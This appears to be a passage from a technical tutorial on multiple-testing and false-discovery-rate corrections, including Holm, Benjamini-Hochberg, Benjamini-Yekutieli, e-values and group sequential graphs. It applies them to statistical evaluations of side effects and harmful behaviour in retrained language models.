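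Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, argues that researchers often correct when they have no reason to. If they run 20 tests and draw a separate conclusion from each, each test still has a 5% error rate. They need a correction only when any one significant result would be enough to establish a joint claim, such as "the filter reduces at least one kind of harm". Rubin cites a review of 109 articles in two psychology journals. In all of them, researchers had corrected for multiple tests but interpreted each test individually. He considers the resulting loss of power unjustified.

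His argument is sound if a developer reports all 20 results with equal prominence to readers who each care about one benchmark. It is much weaker if the developer announces only the benchmarks that improved, because the results then determine which claims the developer makes.

Holm proved that his correction limits the chance of rejecting any true null hypothesis, whichever nulls are true, so evaluators may name the benchmarks that passed. This goes further than Rubin, who also holds that a corrected test of a joint claim cannot establish which of the individual hypotheses is false.

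### Can a correction hide harm?

Stricter thresholds make real effects easier to miss, including harmful ones. Suppose evaluators check a retrained model for ten side effects, including refusal of harmless requests. Retraining has raised the true refusal rate from 5% to 8%. With 1,000 requests per arm, an uncorrected one-sided test at 2.5% has a 78% chance of detecting the increase. After a Bonferroni correction for ten tests, the chance falls to 47%. Holm's procedure raises that chance only slightly if the other nine side effects are absent.

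If observed refusals rise from 50 to 80, the p-value is 0.003. That is above the corrected threshold of 0.0025, so the developer could truthfully report "no significant side effects after correction" despite the 60% increase.

Guidance that the FDA published in 1998 considers corrections appropriate when investigators test for side effects, but adds that the Type II error "is usually of more concern". It also allows investigators to use p-values to flag differences that deserve a closer look.

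A non-inferiority test is a better safeguard because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. With a margin of 3 points, 50 refusals against 80 give a z of zero and a p-value of 0.5, so the developer cannot claim that the model is no worse. The correction's stricter threshold helped to hide harm in the ordinary test, but here it would make the developer's claim of safety harder to support.

Evaluators who use non-inferiority tests still need to test for harm. A non-inferiority test needs a margin for each side effect, and nobody can set one for a problem that nobody has foreseen. A model can also be significantly worse and still within the margin, as the ReAct scaffold was. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore describe a rule at Spotify that also tests every success and safeguard metric for deterioration. They correct these extra tests to limit false alarms, which would block good changes.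 Evaluators who would only investigate after an alarm can leave these tests uncorrected.

### When every benchmark must pass

Suppose the developer will release the retrained model only if it passes a non-inferiority test on all ten side effects. Each test can then use the full alpha of 0.025. If the model has worsened by at least the margin on even one side effect, the developer can falsely claim overall safety only if the model passes the test for that side effect, which has a probability of at most 2.5%. Requiring the model to pass the other nine tests as well can only lower the probability of a false claim. Statisticians call this the intersection-union principle.

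Requiring a model to pass every test reduces power. If a model has no side effects and each of ten independent tests has 80% power, it passes all ten only $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, of the time. To guarantee 80% power overall, Schultzberg and colleagues divide the permitted Type II error of 20% by ten, so each test needs 98% power. That takes about twice as many prompts per benchmark as 80% power does. The FDA rejects reducing the required sample by raising alpha to 0.06 or 0.07 for each outcome, because that would weaken the evidence on outcomes it considers essential.

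The exemption applies only to the all-or-nothing claim. If the model passes nine tests and fails one, the developer may not report the nine successes without correction. A plan that allows claims about individual tests needs Holm's correction.

Requiring an intervention to pass on every benchmark can change the verdict. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold passed Gringras's pooled equivalence test, but both would have failed a requirement of "no more than 2 points worse on any benchmark". ReAct would have failed because it dropped 5.2 points on refusals, and the multi-agent scaffold because of its drop on the bias benchmark.

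Developers usually want evidence of both improvement and no harm. Spotify's rule for product changes requires a significant improvement on at least one success metric and non-inferiority on every safeguard. Under this rule, a retrained model tested on three benchmarks of harmful behaviour and ten side effects needs a threshold of 0.025/3, or 0.0083, for each benchmark, but can use 0.025 for each side effect. Holm's procedure leads to the same release decision as Bonferroni, because its first threshold is also 0.0083. It can then help the developer identify which other benchmarks improved.

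## When should Benjamini-Yekutieli be used to limit the share of false findings?

Holm's correction limits the chance of making even one false claim, which suits a developer deciding whether to release a model. That standard is demanding for a team that screens a retrained model for 200 possible changes in behaviour and plans to re-test whatever it flags. If the team flags 40 changes and two are false, it wastes two follow-up tests and still finds 38 real changes.

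For searches like this, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed in 1995 to limit the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false rejections among all rejections. With $R$ for the number of rejections and $V$ for the number of those that are false,

$$\text{FDR} = E\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right].$$

The maximum in the denominator makes the share zero when there are no rejections. If the intervention changes nothing, every rejection is false, so the share is either 0 or 1 and the FDR equals the family-wise error rate. Otherwise the FDR is at most the family-wise rate and often far below it.

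Suppose an intervention clearly improves 10 of 20 benchmarks and has no effect on the other 10. If the tests are independent, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5% has a false discovery rate of only 2.5%, but about 24% of the time it yields at least one false finding of improvement. That risk may be acceptable in a list of leads, but not for a developer who will cite each benchmark as grounds for release.

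### Ten behaviours at 5%

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure starts by sorting the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest. With $q$ for the permitted FDR, it finds the largest $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i\,q}{m}$$

and rejects the null hypotheses with the $i$ smallest p-values. The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, from 2001, follows the same steps but first divides $q$ by

$$H_m = 1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1m.$$

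This divisor is 2.9 for ten tests and 5.2 for a hundred. The table compares both procedures with Holm's for ten behaviours at the 5% level.

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Yekutieli threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.0056 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.015 | 0.0063 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.0071 | 0.0068 |
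| 5 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.0083 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.024 | 0.030 | 0.0100 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.15 | 0.035 | 0.0125 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | 0.32 | 0.040 | 0.0167 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.045 | 0.0250 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.050 | 0.0500 | 0.0171 |

Benjamini-Hochberg rejects six hypotheses, Holm three and Benjamini-Yekutieli two. Holm's procedure starts from the smallest p-value and stops at the first one that misses its threshold, whereas the other two reject every hypothesis up to the largest p-value that meets its threshold. If the fourth and fifth p-values had been 0.021 and 0.023, the fourth would have missed its threshold of 0.020, but Benjamini-Hochberg would still have rejected all six hypotheses because the sixth p-value met its threshold.

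Benjamini-Yekutieli rejects less than Holm here, even though its guarantee is weaker, because its thresholds start much lower. The $i$-th threshold is higher than Holm's only if $i(m-i+1)$ is larger than $mH_m$. With ten tests, only the fifth and sixth thresholds are higher, and only slightly. With 100 tests, the sixth through the 95th are higher.

In a large family, the choice between Holm's procedure and Benjamini-Yekutieli can decide whether the evaluators find anything. Suppose 40 of 100 behaviours have p-values between 0.001 and 0.003. Holm's procedure rejects none of them, because the smallest p-value would have to be at most 0.0005. Benjamini-Yekutieli rejects all 40, because its threshold for the fortieth-smallest p-value is 0.0039.

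Holm's procedure at 5% also keeps the FDR at or below 5%, however the tests are related. Evaluators with a dozen tests can therefore use it to control either the family-wise error rate or the FDR, as long as they choose it in advance.

### What Benjamini-Hochberg assumes

*Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (Wang, 2022) gives a short argument for independent tests. Let $R'$ be the number of rejections when the p-value of one true null hypothesis is replaced with zero. The procedure rejects this hypothesis exactly when its actual p-value is at most $qR'/m$, and it then makes $R'$ rejections in total. Because the tests are independent, this happens with probability $qR'/m$. The rejection adds $1/R'$ to the share of false findings, so the hypothesis's expected contribution is $q/m$ whatever $R'$ is. With $m_0$ true nulls, the FDR is $qm_0/m$. If four of the ten behaviours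 above had not changed, the FDR would be 2%.

The argument also works, with an inequality in place of the equality, under positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS). Roughly, PRDS means that a higher p-value for a true null never makes the other p-values tend to be lower. For one-sided tests with normal statistics, the statistic of every true null must have a correlation of zero or more with every other statistic (Chi, Ramdas and Wang, 2024, *Multiple testing under negative dependence*).

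Some common AI evaluations meet this condition. If evaluators compare three filters with the same unfiltered model, an unlucky run of the unfiltered model makes all three filters look better, so the test statistics have a correlation of about 0.5. Scores on benchmarks that share items are usually positively correlated too, because a lucky result on the shared items raises several scores together.

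Other evaluations violate the positive-dependence assumption of Benjamini-Hochberg. Suppose a grader sorts responses to one set of prompts into harmful answers, refusals and safe answers, and the evaluators test whether retraining reduced harmful answers and whether it reduced refusals. No response can be both harmful and a refusal, so when one count is low by chance, the other tends to be high, and the two tests are negatively correlated. Comparisons of successive model versions are also negatively correlated. If version B scores well by chance, it looks better than version A and makes version C look worse, so the two comparisons have a correlation of about −0.5. Chi and colleagues give round-robin tournaments as another example. Leaderboards that pit language models against each other have the same structure, since one model's win is another's loss.

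Two-sided tests fall outside the proof even when all the correlations are positive. A two-sided p-value is small if z is far above or far below zero. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, explains that these two cases shift correlated statistics in opposite directions. A z of 3 and a z of −3 on the true null give the same p-value, but if another benchmark has a real positive effect, the 3 suggests that shared noise has exaggerated that effect, while the −3 suggests that noise has hidden part of it.

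Benjamini-Hochberg can still limit the share of false findings when the p-values violate PRDS. *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (Goeman, 2026) points out that PRDS restricts every combination of p-values, whereas the guarantee requires only one particular average to stay at or below 1. However, evaluators can rarely check that average.

### Why dividing by the harmonic sum always works

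Benjamini-Yekutieli needs no such condition. Write $q' = q/H_m$ for the reduced level, and divide the range from 0 to $q'$ into $m$ steps of width $q'/m$. If a true null's p-value falls in step $j$, the procedure can reject that hypothesis only if it makes at least $j$ rejections in all. The false rejection then adds at most $1/j$ to the false share. The p-value of a true null falls in any given step with probability $q'/m$, so its expected contribution is at most

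$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{q'}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{j} = \frac{q' H_m}{m} = \frac{q}{m}.$$

Summing this over the $m_0$ true nulls gives an FDR of at most $qm_0/m$. This bound holds however the tests are related, because the proof doesn't use their relationship.

It also shows that the worst case reaches the limit only if, for every step $j$, the total number of rejections is exactly $j$ whenever a true null's p-value falls in that step. Mathematicians can construct this pattern, but a set of benchmarks is very unlikely to produce it.

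Armstrong (2022), in *False Discovery Rate Adjustments for Average Significance Level Controlling Tests*, showed that Benjamini-Yekutieli still works if some tests produce too many false positives and others too few, as long as they balance out. The proof adds up probabilities across tests, so these need to be right only on average. In the same situation, Benjamini-Hochberg can exceed its limit even if the tests are independent.

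### Is the penalty worth paying?

Most researchers choose not to use the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction. Chi and colleagues write that they have rarely seen it used, because it reduces statistical power so much, and they call the resulting gap between theory and practice "mildly unsettling".

For about 20 years, many researchers believed that Benjamini-Hochberg kept the false discovery rate (FDR) within its limit for two-sided normal tests with any correlations. Dobriban disproved this in July 2026, with a proof that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro found after about 90 minutes of reasoning. In the counterexample, Benjamini-Hochberg with a 1% limit has an FDR above 1.04% once the number of tests is large enough.

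The excess can be larger than that. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, constructed correlated normal tests for which the FDR at a nominal 5% is about 6.3% for two-sided tests and 8.1% for one-sided tests. The relative excess grows as the nominal level falls. At a nominal 1%, the FDR is about 1.4% for two-sided tests and 1.8% for one-sided tests.

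These examples are hand-built, and typical correlations do much less damage. Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, simulated 10,000 two-sided tests, 90% of them true nulls, with a nominal FDR of 10%. The expected false share would be 9% if the tests were independent, and the average was still 9.0% with typical correlations of about 0.1. Sun explains that noise which produces more false discoveries also raises the total number of discoveries, so the ratio stays roughly the same. This fails in Dobriban's counterexample because, in rare cases, the shared noise pushes the true nulls away from zero while pulling the real effects towards it.

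Correlation had a much bigger effect on the false share in individual datasets. In Sun's simulation, the standard deviation of that share was about 5 percentage points when tests were correlated and about 1 point when they were independent. A team that screens a model once could easily have a false share of 15% while using a procedure whose long-run average is 9%. Benjamini-Yekutieli does not prevent this, because it also limits only the average. Sun's theory also assumes weak correlation and a very large number of tests, with a sizeable fraction rejected, so it offers little reassurance about a dozen closely related benchmarks.

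Could evaluators keep Benjamini-Hochberg and simply run it at a somewhat stricter level? Wei (2026), in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, proved an upper limit on the FDR for normal tests that holds for any correlations and any number of tests. For two-sided tests it is

$$\text{FDR} \le u\left(1 + \ln\frac1u\right), \qquad u = e\,q\,\frac{m_0}{m},$$

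when $u$ is below 1. To guarantee 5% from this formula without knowing $m_0$, evaluators would have to run Benjamini-Hochberg at about 0.32%. Benjamini-Yekutieli is less strict than that for any family of fewer than about three million tests. Wei's result settles a theoretical question, but for evaluators who need a proven limit it does not yet replace the older correction.

*Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (Xu, Solari and colleagues, 2025) extends closed testing to the FDR. Its closed Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure recovers part of the lost power. Like the original, it is valid under any dependence, but it often rejects more hypotheses and never rejects fewer. Goeman used the same idea to improve Benjamini-Hochberg under PRDS. Both papers report results at 5% on the same datasets, four of which appear below.

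| Hypotheses | Benjamini-Yekutieli | Closed Benjamini-Yekutieli | Benjamini-Hochberg | Closed Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| 4,289 | 129 | 145 | 767 | 801 |
| 4,919 | 614 | 677 | 1,340 | 1,412 |
| 7,128 | 617 | 648 | 1,249 | 1,275 |

A team that re-tests every flag on fresh prompts should use Benjamini-Hochberg and describe how its tests are related. The original Benjamini-Yekutieli correction loses between about half and five sixths of the findings, which is too many for such a team. Even if the share of false findings reached the 8.1% in Lei's one-sided example, a list of 40 flags would contain about three false ones instead of two, and the re-test would probably catch them.

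Benjamini-Yekutieli, preferably in its closed form, is the better choice when the results of a large screen go straight into a published claim, such as "at most 5% of these 60 side effects are expected to be false", and the tests may be negatively correlated or related in unknown ways. For a small family of tests, Holm's procedure usually yields about as many findings and supports a stronger claim.

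### The same idea with e-values

Evaluators who measure evidence with e-values instead of p-values can avoid the harmonic sum. The e-BH procedure, which Wang and Aaditya Ramdas introduced in 2022, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th largest e-value is at least $m/(kq)$, and rejects the hypotheses with the $k$ largest e-values. With ten tests at 5%, a hypothesis needs an e-value of at least 200 to be rejected alone, but six can be rejected together if each has an e-value of at least 33.3.

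The e-BH procedure controls the FDR under any dependence between tests. If it makes $R$ rejections, every rejected hypothesis has an e-value $E$ of at least $m/(qR)$, so each false rejection adds $1/R \le qE/m$ to the false share. The average e-value of a true null is at most 1, so each true null contributes at most $q/m$ on average. Averages add whether or not the tests are related, and there are at most $m$ true nulls, so the average false share is at most $q$.

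The penalty reappears if evaluators start from p-values. Wang shows that Benjamini-Yekutieli is e-BH applied to p-values after a particular conversion into e-values. In the ten-test example, the three smallest p-values, 0.0008, 0.003 and 0.006, become e-values of 200, 100 and 50. Two rejections require e-values of at least 100 and three require at least 66.7, so e-BH also rejects two. The conversion needs the harmonic sum to make the converted values average 1 under the null. An evaluation that collects e-values from the start avoids this penalty, but its individual tests are often less powerful.

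### Hypotheses that arrive one at a time

All the procedures so far need the full set of p-values before they can reject any hypothesis. A team that audits a model for months cannot always wait, because an early finding may determine what it tests next. With online FDR methods, the team can decide whether to reject each hypothesis as it arrives, without knowing how many will follow.

They do this with a budget called alpha-wealth. Each test uses some of it, and using more allows a more lenient threshold. Discoveries let later tests use more alpha-wealth because the FDR is a share of all discoveries. One false finding is 50% of two discoveries but only 2.5% of 40. If a team tests a long run of bad ideas and makes no discoveries, its thresholds become stricter.

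SAFFRON, an online method from 2018, also uses the number of large p-values to estimate how many of the tested nulls are true. The p-value of a true null is above 0.5 about half the time, whereas a strong real effect almost never produces one that large. Doubling the number of p-values above 0.5 therefore gives a rough estimate of the number of true nulls. In the ten-test example, two p-values are above 0.5, which suggests about four true nulls. When few p-values are large, SAFFRON can use looser significance thresholds.

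#### A search for unexpected side effects

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) used SAFFRON in a program that looks for differences between a model and a modified version of it. The program sends both models the same prompts, grouped by topic. For each group, GPT-5 reads 20 pairs of responses and writes a hypothesis about how the models differ.

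To test the hypothesis, a second, cheaper model then scores how well responses to other prompts in the group fit the description of the original model, without being shown which model wrote each response. A one-sided test checks whether the original model's responses score higher. Pope and colleagues also report the AUC, the probability that a random response from the original model outscores a random one from the modified model. An AUC of 0.5 means that the hypothesis distinguishes the models no better than chance.

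During the search, SAFFRON selects hypotheses for a running summary of themes already covered, which steers GPT-5 towards new themes. Once all the p-values are available, Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% determines which hypotheses count as validated in each set of prompts.

Pope and colleagues first checked that the program could find differences they had planted. They instructed one copy of a model to answer as one of 36 personas, such as a narcissist or a supporter of gun rights, and repeated the search four times for each. The program recovered the persona in every run, though on average only 65% of the prompt groups led to a matching hypothesis.

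They then examined three real interventions, using prompts from Persona (statements about attitudes and behaviour), BOLD (openings of Wikipedia sentences) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The table gives the average number of validated hypotheses over three runs.

| Intervention | Persona, of 135 | BOLD, of 50 | TruthfulQA, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Llama 3.1 8B on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
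| Editing ten facts in Llama 3 8B | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Training Llama 2 7B to forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

Editing facts had the most surprising side effects. One of the ten edits changed the city where a theatre director had lived to Tirana, the capital of Albania, and the edited model kept bringing up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. It was also more likely to justify harm or deception. A conventional test of yes-or-no answers to the Persona statements had found almost no change. The model trained to forget Harry Potter left sentences unfinished or got facts wrong more often, but these differences were slight, with no AUC above 0.644.

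Benjamini-Hochberg validated none of 135 hypotheses for Harry Potter on the Persona prompts in any of the three runs. This is a useful check because, if an intervention has no effect on a set of prompts, the procedure should validate something in at most about 5% of runs.

The proof that Benjamini-Hochberg works for independent tests does not strictly cover this study, because early results influence which hypotheses GPT-5 writes later. Benjamini-Yekutieli would remove that doubt, but the number of findings lost would depend on the intervention. For the reasoning model on Persona prompts, Benjamini-Hochberg accepted hypotheses with an AUC as low as 0.593. Benjamini-Yekutieli would have required about 0.63, but the validated hypotheses averaged 0.74, so most would probably have survived. For the fact editing, it would have required at least 0.61, and the 41 validated hypotheses averaged only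 0.626, so many of them would have been lost.

The choice of scoring model mattered at least as much. When Pope and colleagues switched the scoring model to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite or GPT-5-nano, the average number of validated hypotheses for the fact editing fell from 29 per set of prompts to 14 and 17, respectively. Each hypothesis is also validated as a whole, so one that combines several differences can pass even if one of them is wrong. The program costs about nine cents per hypothesis, which makes it a cheap way to decide which side effects to test separately.

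## How can one plan cover repeated looks and many hypotheses together?

A team that tests three benchmarks at two looks runs six tests. Suppose retraining has no effect, the benchmarks are independent, and the looks come at half and full information. The team wants a one-sided family-wise error rate of 2.5%, but correcting only for the repeated looks or only for the multiple benchmarks leaves the actual rate well above that.

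| Correction | Chance of at least one false claim |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0% |
| Holm's correction at each look, nothing for the repeated looks | 4.3% |
| Alpha-spending at 2.5% on each benchmark, nothing for the number of benchmarks | 7.3% |
| Both | 2.5% |

The team applies Holm's correction at each of the two looks, which limits the error at each look to 2.5%, but the error over both looks can be higher. Alpha-spending limits the error over both looks to 2.5%, but only for one of the three benchmarks.

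The simplest valid plan gives each benchmark a third of alpha, 0.0083, and spends that amount over the looks with a spending function. This is a Bonferroni correction, and evaluators can improve on it as Holm did for a single look.

### Passing alpha from one benchmark to the next

The part of alpha currently assigned to one hypothesis is its local alpha. The group sequential Holm procedure works as follows:

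1. Give each of the $m$ hypotheses a local alpha of $\alpha/m$ and its own spending function.
2. At each look, compute the threshold for every remaining hypothesis from its local alpha, and reject any null hypothesis whose p-value is at or below its threshold.
3. After each rejection, divide the rejected hypothesis's local alpha equally among those that remain. Recompute their thresholds and test the same data again.
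4. When no further hypothesis passes, collect more data for the rest.

With O'Brien-Fleming-like spending, a hypothesis with local alpha $\gamma$ has a p-value threshold of $2 - 2\Phi(z_{\gamma/2}/\sqrt{t})$ at its first look, where $t$ is the fraction of the planned information collected by then. The table applies this formula to three benchmarks at $t = 0.5$, with a total alpha of 0.025.

| Benchmark | p-value | Local alpha when tested | Threshold | Decision |
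|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 0.0001 | 0.0083 | 0.00019 | Reject |
| Fraud | 0.0003 | 0.0125 | 0.00041 | Reject |
| Weapons | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.0015 | Continue |

The fraud result is significant only because the fraud test gains half of the cyberattack benchmark's alpha. The weapons benchmark is then tested with the full alpha, but its p-value of 0.01 is still too large to reject the null at an interim look. An ordinary Holm correction, which doesn't account for a second look, would have compared the same three p-values with 0.0083, 0.0125 and 0.025 and rejected all three nulls.

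The transfer matters most at the final analysis. The weapons benchmark would need a final p-value of about 0.0083 or lower with its original local alpha, but only 0.0245 or lower with the full alpha. If retraining lowers harmful responses on that benchmark from 10% to 6%, and each arm answers 1,000 prompts, the transfer raises power from about 82% to 91%.

This procedure keeps the family-wise error rate at or below alpha, and the proof follows Holm's, with a boundary in place of a single threshold. If $m_0$ nulls are true, a false rejection can occur only if the test statistic for at least one of them crosses the boundary for a local alpha of $\alpha/m_0$ at some look. The probability of that is at most alpha. The benchmarks may depend on each other in any way. The proof uses the joint normal model only for the successive looks at one benchmark.

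The proof also assumes that a higher local alpha never makes the threshold stricter at any look. Le, Yi and He (2026) note in *graphMTP*, a paper on software for these procedures, that Pocock-like spending always meets this condition and that O'Brien-Fleming-like spending meets it for any local alpha up to about 0.317. A plan that mixes the two functions could violate it. Pocock-like spending at a local alpha of 0.0083 allows a first-look threshold of 0.0052. If the plan switched to O'Brien-Fleming-like spending once the benchmark had received the full 0.025, that threshold would fall to 0.0015 and the proof would no longer hold. The safest course is to use the same spending function for a benchmark at every local alpha.

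### Ordered and weighted claims

Holm's procedure can give some claims more weight than others, but a developer may also want to test one claim only after another has succeeded. In 2009 Frank Bretz and colleagues introduced a way to draw such plans as graphs. Each hypothesis is a node with a starting local alpha, and the arrows leaving it show what share of its alpha goes to each other hypothesis if it is rejected. In 2013 Willi Maurer and Bretz added interim looks by giving each hypothesis a spending function.

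Write $\alpha_j$ for the local alpha of hypothesis $j$ and $g_{ij}$ for the share that passes from $i$ to $j$. When the evaluators reject hypothesis $r$, they update the remaining hypotheses with

$$\alpha_j \to \alpha_j + \alpha_r\, g_{rj}, \qquad g_{ij} \to \frac{g_{ij} + g_{ir}\,g_{rj}}{1 - g_{ir}\,g_{ri}}.$$

The second formula redirects arrows that used to pass through $r$. If its denominator is zero, the new share is zero. One of Le and colleagues' examples has two main hypotheses and a third that starts with no alpha. When a hypothesis is rejected, half of its alpha goes to each of the other two. In a safety evaluation, the two main hypotheses might be that the intervention reduces harmful responses on cyberattacks and that it reduces them on fraud. The third might be that it does not raise refusals of harmless requests by more than the margin.

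| Stage | Cyberattacks | Fraud | Harmless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0 |
| After rejecting cyberattacks | – | 0.01875 | 0.00625 |
| After rejecting both | – | – | 0.025 |

The evaluators can test the third claim after either of the other two succeeds, but at a stricter significance threshold than if both succeed. Holm's procedure is the graph in which all hypotheses start with equal shares of alpha and all arrows have equal weights. A fixed sequence gives all of alpha to the first hypothesis and passes it to the next one after each rejection.

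When a fixed sequence includes interim looks, every hypothesis in it needs its own group sequential boundary, a result that Danzer, Rufibach and colleagues (2025) credit to Ekkehard Glimm and colleagues in *Exhausting the type I error level in event-driven group-sequential designs*. Testing the second hypothesis only after the first succeeds does not remove this need. If the first effect is large enough to show at the first look, the second hypothesis is tested at 0.025 at both looks, and its error rate rises to 4.2%. The specimen plan for the retraining example avoids this problem because it tests harmless refusals only once, on a sample of fixed size.

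#### Spend the new alpha now or save it?

When a hypothesis receives alpha at an interim look, researchers can use it at once or keep it for the final test. Danzer and colleagues compared these choices in simulated cancer trials that measured survival without the disease progressing, which gives an early answer, and overall survival, which takes longer. They gave the first outcome a one-sided alpha of 0.005 and the second 0.02.

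In the scenario reported in most detail, a trial that put all of its alpha on overall survival had 83.1% power for that outcome. Splitting alpha between two outcomes without transfers reduced this to 80.7%, and allowing transfers raised it to about 82.3%. Also using the correlation between the outcomes raised it to 82.6%.

In the designs that tested overall survival at both looks, spending the transferred alpha immediately gave the trial a 43% chance of stopping early for success, compared with 14% if the investigators saved it for the second look. Spending it immediately lowered power by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Evaluators who pay experts to grade responses should therefore usually spend it at once. As with a single hypothesis, they have to fix the spending function beforehand, but here they must do so for each level of alpha that a benchmark may reach.

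#### Using the overlap between tests

Like Holm's correction, these graphs don't account for correlation between tests, so they waste alpha when one test uses a subset of another's data. *Type I error control and interim monitoring for co-primary hypotheses* (Hu, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes a COVID-19 trial that tests a treatment in all patients and in a subgroup expected to make up 80% of them. A Bonferroni correction would test each hypothesis at a two-sided 0.025. Accounting for the overlap raises this to 0.0347 while keeping the total error at 5%. A team that tests its whole pool of harmful prompts and one large category within it could make the same correction.

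This approach is risky because the planned correlation is only an estimate. Hu and colleagues worked through an extreme case in which investigators treat the two tests as perfectly correlated for three interim looks, then learn that each test should have had an alpha of 0.035 instead of 0.05. With Pocock-type spending, they have already used more than 0.035 and have no alpha left for the final test, but with O'Brien-Fleming-like spending they have used so little that the mistake barely matters.

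### Sequential p-values

Instead of recomputing boundaries after every transfer, evaluators can convert each interim result into a p-value that already accounts for the looks. Kluge and Brannath (2026), in *Informative simultaneous confidence intervals in graphical group sequential test procedures*, give the formal definitions. Let $p_k$ be the ordinary p-value at look $k$, and $c_k(\gamma)$ the threshold at that look for a hypothesis with local alpha $\gamma$. The repeated p-value $r_k$ and the sequential p-value $s_k$ are

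$$r_k = \sup\{\gamma : p_k > c_k(\gamma)\}, \qquad s_k = \min(r_1, \dots, r_k).$$

In words, $r_k$ is the smallest local alpha at which the current result would be enough for a rejection, and $s_k$ is the smallest at which any result so far would have been. For O'Brien-Fleming-like spending, the first look has a simple conversion:

$$r_1 = 2 - 2\Phi\bigl(\sqrt{t_1}\; z_{p_1/2}\bigr).$$

The three interim p-values in the example, 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.01, become 0.0059, 0.0106 and 0.069. Ordinary Holm thresholds of 0.0083, 0.0125 and 0.025 now lead to the right decision, which is to reject the first two nulls and continue testing the third.

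#### Does an earlier, stronger result still count?

Evidence from a benchmark may be strong at one look and weaker at the next. Kluge and Brannath illustrate the problem with an example that tests four hypotheses in a fixed order over two looks, with an alpha of 0.025.

| Hypothesis | Repeated p-value, first look | Repeated p-value, second look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
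| 3 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

If data collection continues for all four, the conclusion depends on the rule:

| Rule | Nulls rejected |
|---|---|
| Start the sequence again at the second look, using only current results | None |
| Keep earlier rejections, and test the rest on current results | 1 and 2 |
| Use each hypothesis's best look (the sequential p-value) | All four |
| Use best looks to pass on alpha, then require each current result to pass | 2 and 4 |

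All four rules limit the family-wise error rate to 2.5%, so the choice between them has to rest on other grounds. Maurer and Bretz, like Glimm and colleagues, prefer the second rule. They find it unconvincing to claim success at the second look because of a first-look result that has since weakened, and they expect to lose very little power by ruling out such claims. But the second rule treats hypotheses 1 and 3 differently although their results are identical, because hypothesis 1 came up for testing before its evidence weakened. Kluge and Brannath propose the fourth rule as a compromise. It uses current evidence consistently, but a developer who ranked the claims by importance would have to explain why the second is accepted without the first.

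The inconsistency in the second rule goes away if the team stops collecting data on a benchmark once it has rejected that benchmark's null. A team that wants to keep collecting data, perhaps because early estimates exaggerate the effect, should name its rule in the plan. Otherwise it can choose among four defensible sets of claims after seeing the data.

These procedures also make it hard to report the size of an improvement. Their standard simultaneous confidence bounds keep the lower limit for a rejected hypothesis at exactly zero until every null in the family is rejected, so an evaluator can conclude that cyberattack responses improved but not by how much. Kluge and Brannath's bounds are more informative because they reserve some of the alpha that a rejected hypothesis would otherwise pass on, which slightly reduces power.

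### Benjamini-Yekutieli at a data-dependent stop

A team screening a model for 100 changes in behaviour may want to limit the false discovery rate instead, and to stop when the list of findings looks long enough. The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure requires only that, for each true null, the probability of a p-value at or below any value $u$ is at most $u$. Sequential p-values have this property even if the team uses the results to decide at which look to stop.

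To see why, suppose the team had continued to the last planned look $K$. The final value $s_K$ is at or below $u$ exactly when the spending test with local alpha $u$ crosses its boundary at some look, which under the null has probability at most $u$. Since $s_k$ never rises from one look to the next, its value at an earlier stop is at least $s_K$. Stopping early therefore cannot make a false finding more likely, whatever the reason for stopping.

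Ordinary interim p-values lack the property because they don't account for the other looks. For the three benchmarks, the Benjamini-Yekutieli thresholds at a false discovery rate of 5% are 0.0091, 0.0182 and 0.0273. The ordinary p-values all meet their thresholds, including the 0.01 for weapons, but the sequential p-values support only two findings and leave weapons out.

*Always Valid Inference* (2015), written for online experiments, defines p-values that remain valid at any stopping time, even one with no upper limit. Evaluators can apply the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure to these p-values too. The benchmarks can also share data. *Sequential FDR and pFDR control under arbitrary dependence* (2024), which applies sequential tests to drug-safety databases, allows the data streams for different hypotheses to overlap or even be identical, as they are when evaluators score one set of responses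 for many behaviours.

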